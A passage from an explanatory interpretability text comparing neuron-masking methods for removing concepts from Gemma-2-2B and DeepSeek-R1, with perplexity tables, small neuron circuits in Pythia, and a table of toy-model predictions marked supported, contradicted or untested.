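How a neuron is used matters in larger models too. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one concept from a model while keeping related ones. They used Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The concepts were classes from five labelled datasets, such as nouns in a dataset of parts of speech or sport in a dataset of news topics.

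Concepts shared many of the same neurons. In Gemma, about 38% of the most active neurons were common to all four parts of speech. Zeroing the neurons most active for one concept should therefore also damage the others.

The team compared several methods, including full masking, range masking and its own method, APP. Full masking sets the selected neurons to zero on every input. Range masking sets them to zero only when their activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target concept. APP applies to all neurons and reduces each activation according to how strongly it indicates the target concept. For example, if an activation's density is 0.3 for the target and a total of 0.2 for the other concepts, the probability of the target is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so APP keeps 40% of the activation.

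The table gives the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. Lower perplexity means better predictions. These figures are for the original models, without an autoencoder.

| Dataset | Gemma, full masking | Gemma, range masking | Gemma, APP | DeepSeek, full masking | DeepSeek, range masking | DeepSeek, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.87 | 2.26 | 0.57 | 2.71 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
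| News topics | 16.91 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 5.67 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 17.44 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 10.92 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 4.71 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Named entities | 23.60 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 6.90 | 1.32 | 0.04 |

Range masking is the most informative comparison for the toy prediction because it sets the same kind of neuron to the same value as full masking, but on fewer inputs. For parts of speech in Gemma, the two methods lowered accuracy on the target concept by about 70 and 71 percentage points, but full masking raised perplexity ten times as much as range masking. Much of that increase must come from changing activations outside the target's usual range, where the neurons were serving other functions.

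Both methods also greatly reduced accuracy on the other parts of speech, by an average of 55 points with range masking and 59 with full masking. This fits the prediction that features sharing neurons are damaged together.

APP raises perplexity only slightly, partly because it removes less. It lowered accuracy by only 28 points on the target part of speech, but by just 5 on the others. The difference between these two drops was larger for APP than for full masking on all five datasets in DeepSeek but only three in Gemma. Fereidouni and colleagues report most results from a single run, though repeated runs on selected datasets gave the same outcomes.

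Setting neurons to zero also adds to the damage, because some of the plotted neurons have activations far from zero for every concept. Full masking moves them to values that the rest of the network rarely receives. The experiment changed many neurons at once, and those neurons were coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, so it can't confirm a prediction for one MLP neuron. It does show that the damage depends on which inputs we change a neuron on.

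### Small circuits in the neuron basis

Despite this sharing, other experiments have found small sets of MLP neurons with strong effects. Arora and colleagues report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Besides the subject–verb agreement circuit of about 100 neurons, they studied questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented separate steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

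*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes an even smaller circuit, with 18 MLP neurons in Pythia-1B. The team used gradients on 400 examples to choose candidate neurons, then tested them causally. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 by gradient, whether or not the gradient could pass through later MLPs. They also ranked in the top 35 by integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients at several points between two activations. This suggests that gradients can rank the neurons for a task fairly reliably, although some of the agreement is unsurprising because the candidates were chosen by gradient.

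Neurons in a small circuit can also serve other tasks. If a model with 12,000 neurons performed 1,000 tasks, each with a circuit of 100 neurons, the average neuron would belong to about eight circuits. The toy network trained with the fourth-power loss has the same structure on a smaller scale. We therefore can't tell from one task's circuit what else would suffer if we zeroed one of its neurons.

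Training can also limit the number of connections directly. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with mostly zero weights and then pruned them to isolate the circuit for each task. In the toy calculation, changing a neuron with few nonzero weights can damage only a few features, so the damage should be easier to predict in such a model. But sparser weights made the models less capable at a given size, and ordinary language models don't have this restriction. When Drori repeated the approach, some of the small, readable circuits did not reflect how the model computed its answers, so a short list of connections can still give a wrong prediction.

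### Supported, contradicted and untested predictions

The table sorts the toy models' predictions by the evidence from language models. "Supported" means a result agrees with the prediction in the setting described, not that anyone has confirmed the formula.

| Toy prediction | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a neuron damages some features and leaves others nearly intact | Supported | Context neurons in Pythia, measured by average loss |
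| Pushing along one feature affects another more when their directions overlap more | Supported | Feature directions in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, with weak and mixed effects from prompts |
| How often features are active, and how much the output depends on them, determines the cost of an overlap | Supported | Deleted connections in a one-layer transformer |
| Some connections matter because they suppress false readings | Supported | One newline feature in the same transformer |
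| The size of an overlap or weight is enough to rank the damage | Contradicted | Large but ineffective weights in the same transformer |
| Neurons with a larger total of squared weights do more damage when zeroed | Contradicted in part | Weak effects from masking super-neurons |
| A feature's lost signal grows with the square of its component on the neuron | Untested | None |
| Zeroing a neuron causes false readings between features with opposite signs on it | Untested | None |
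| The total signal lost by removing a feature's direction is 1/D_i for an embedding of length 1 | Untested | None |

The two predictions that these experiments contradict are shortcuts that use only weights. The experiments don't contradict the full calculation, which also needs the inputs. They don't confirm it either, because none involved listing the features on one MLP neuron in advance and then measuring the damage to each.

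The one-layer transformer would be a good place to test these predictions because it has no later layers that could repair the damage and no normalisation to rescale the output. Zeroing neuron k therefore changes the logits by exactly −h_k times a fixed list of numbers, one for each output token, which we can calculate from the weights. From this we can calculate the exact change in loss on each token. We would only have to estimate how much each feature contributes to h_k, so a wrong prediction would suggest that the cause was the feature dictionary or other features active at the same time. The layer has only 1,024 neurons, so one could test them all.
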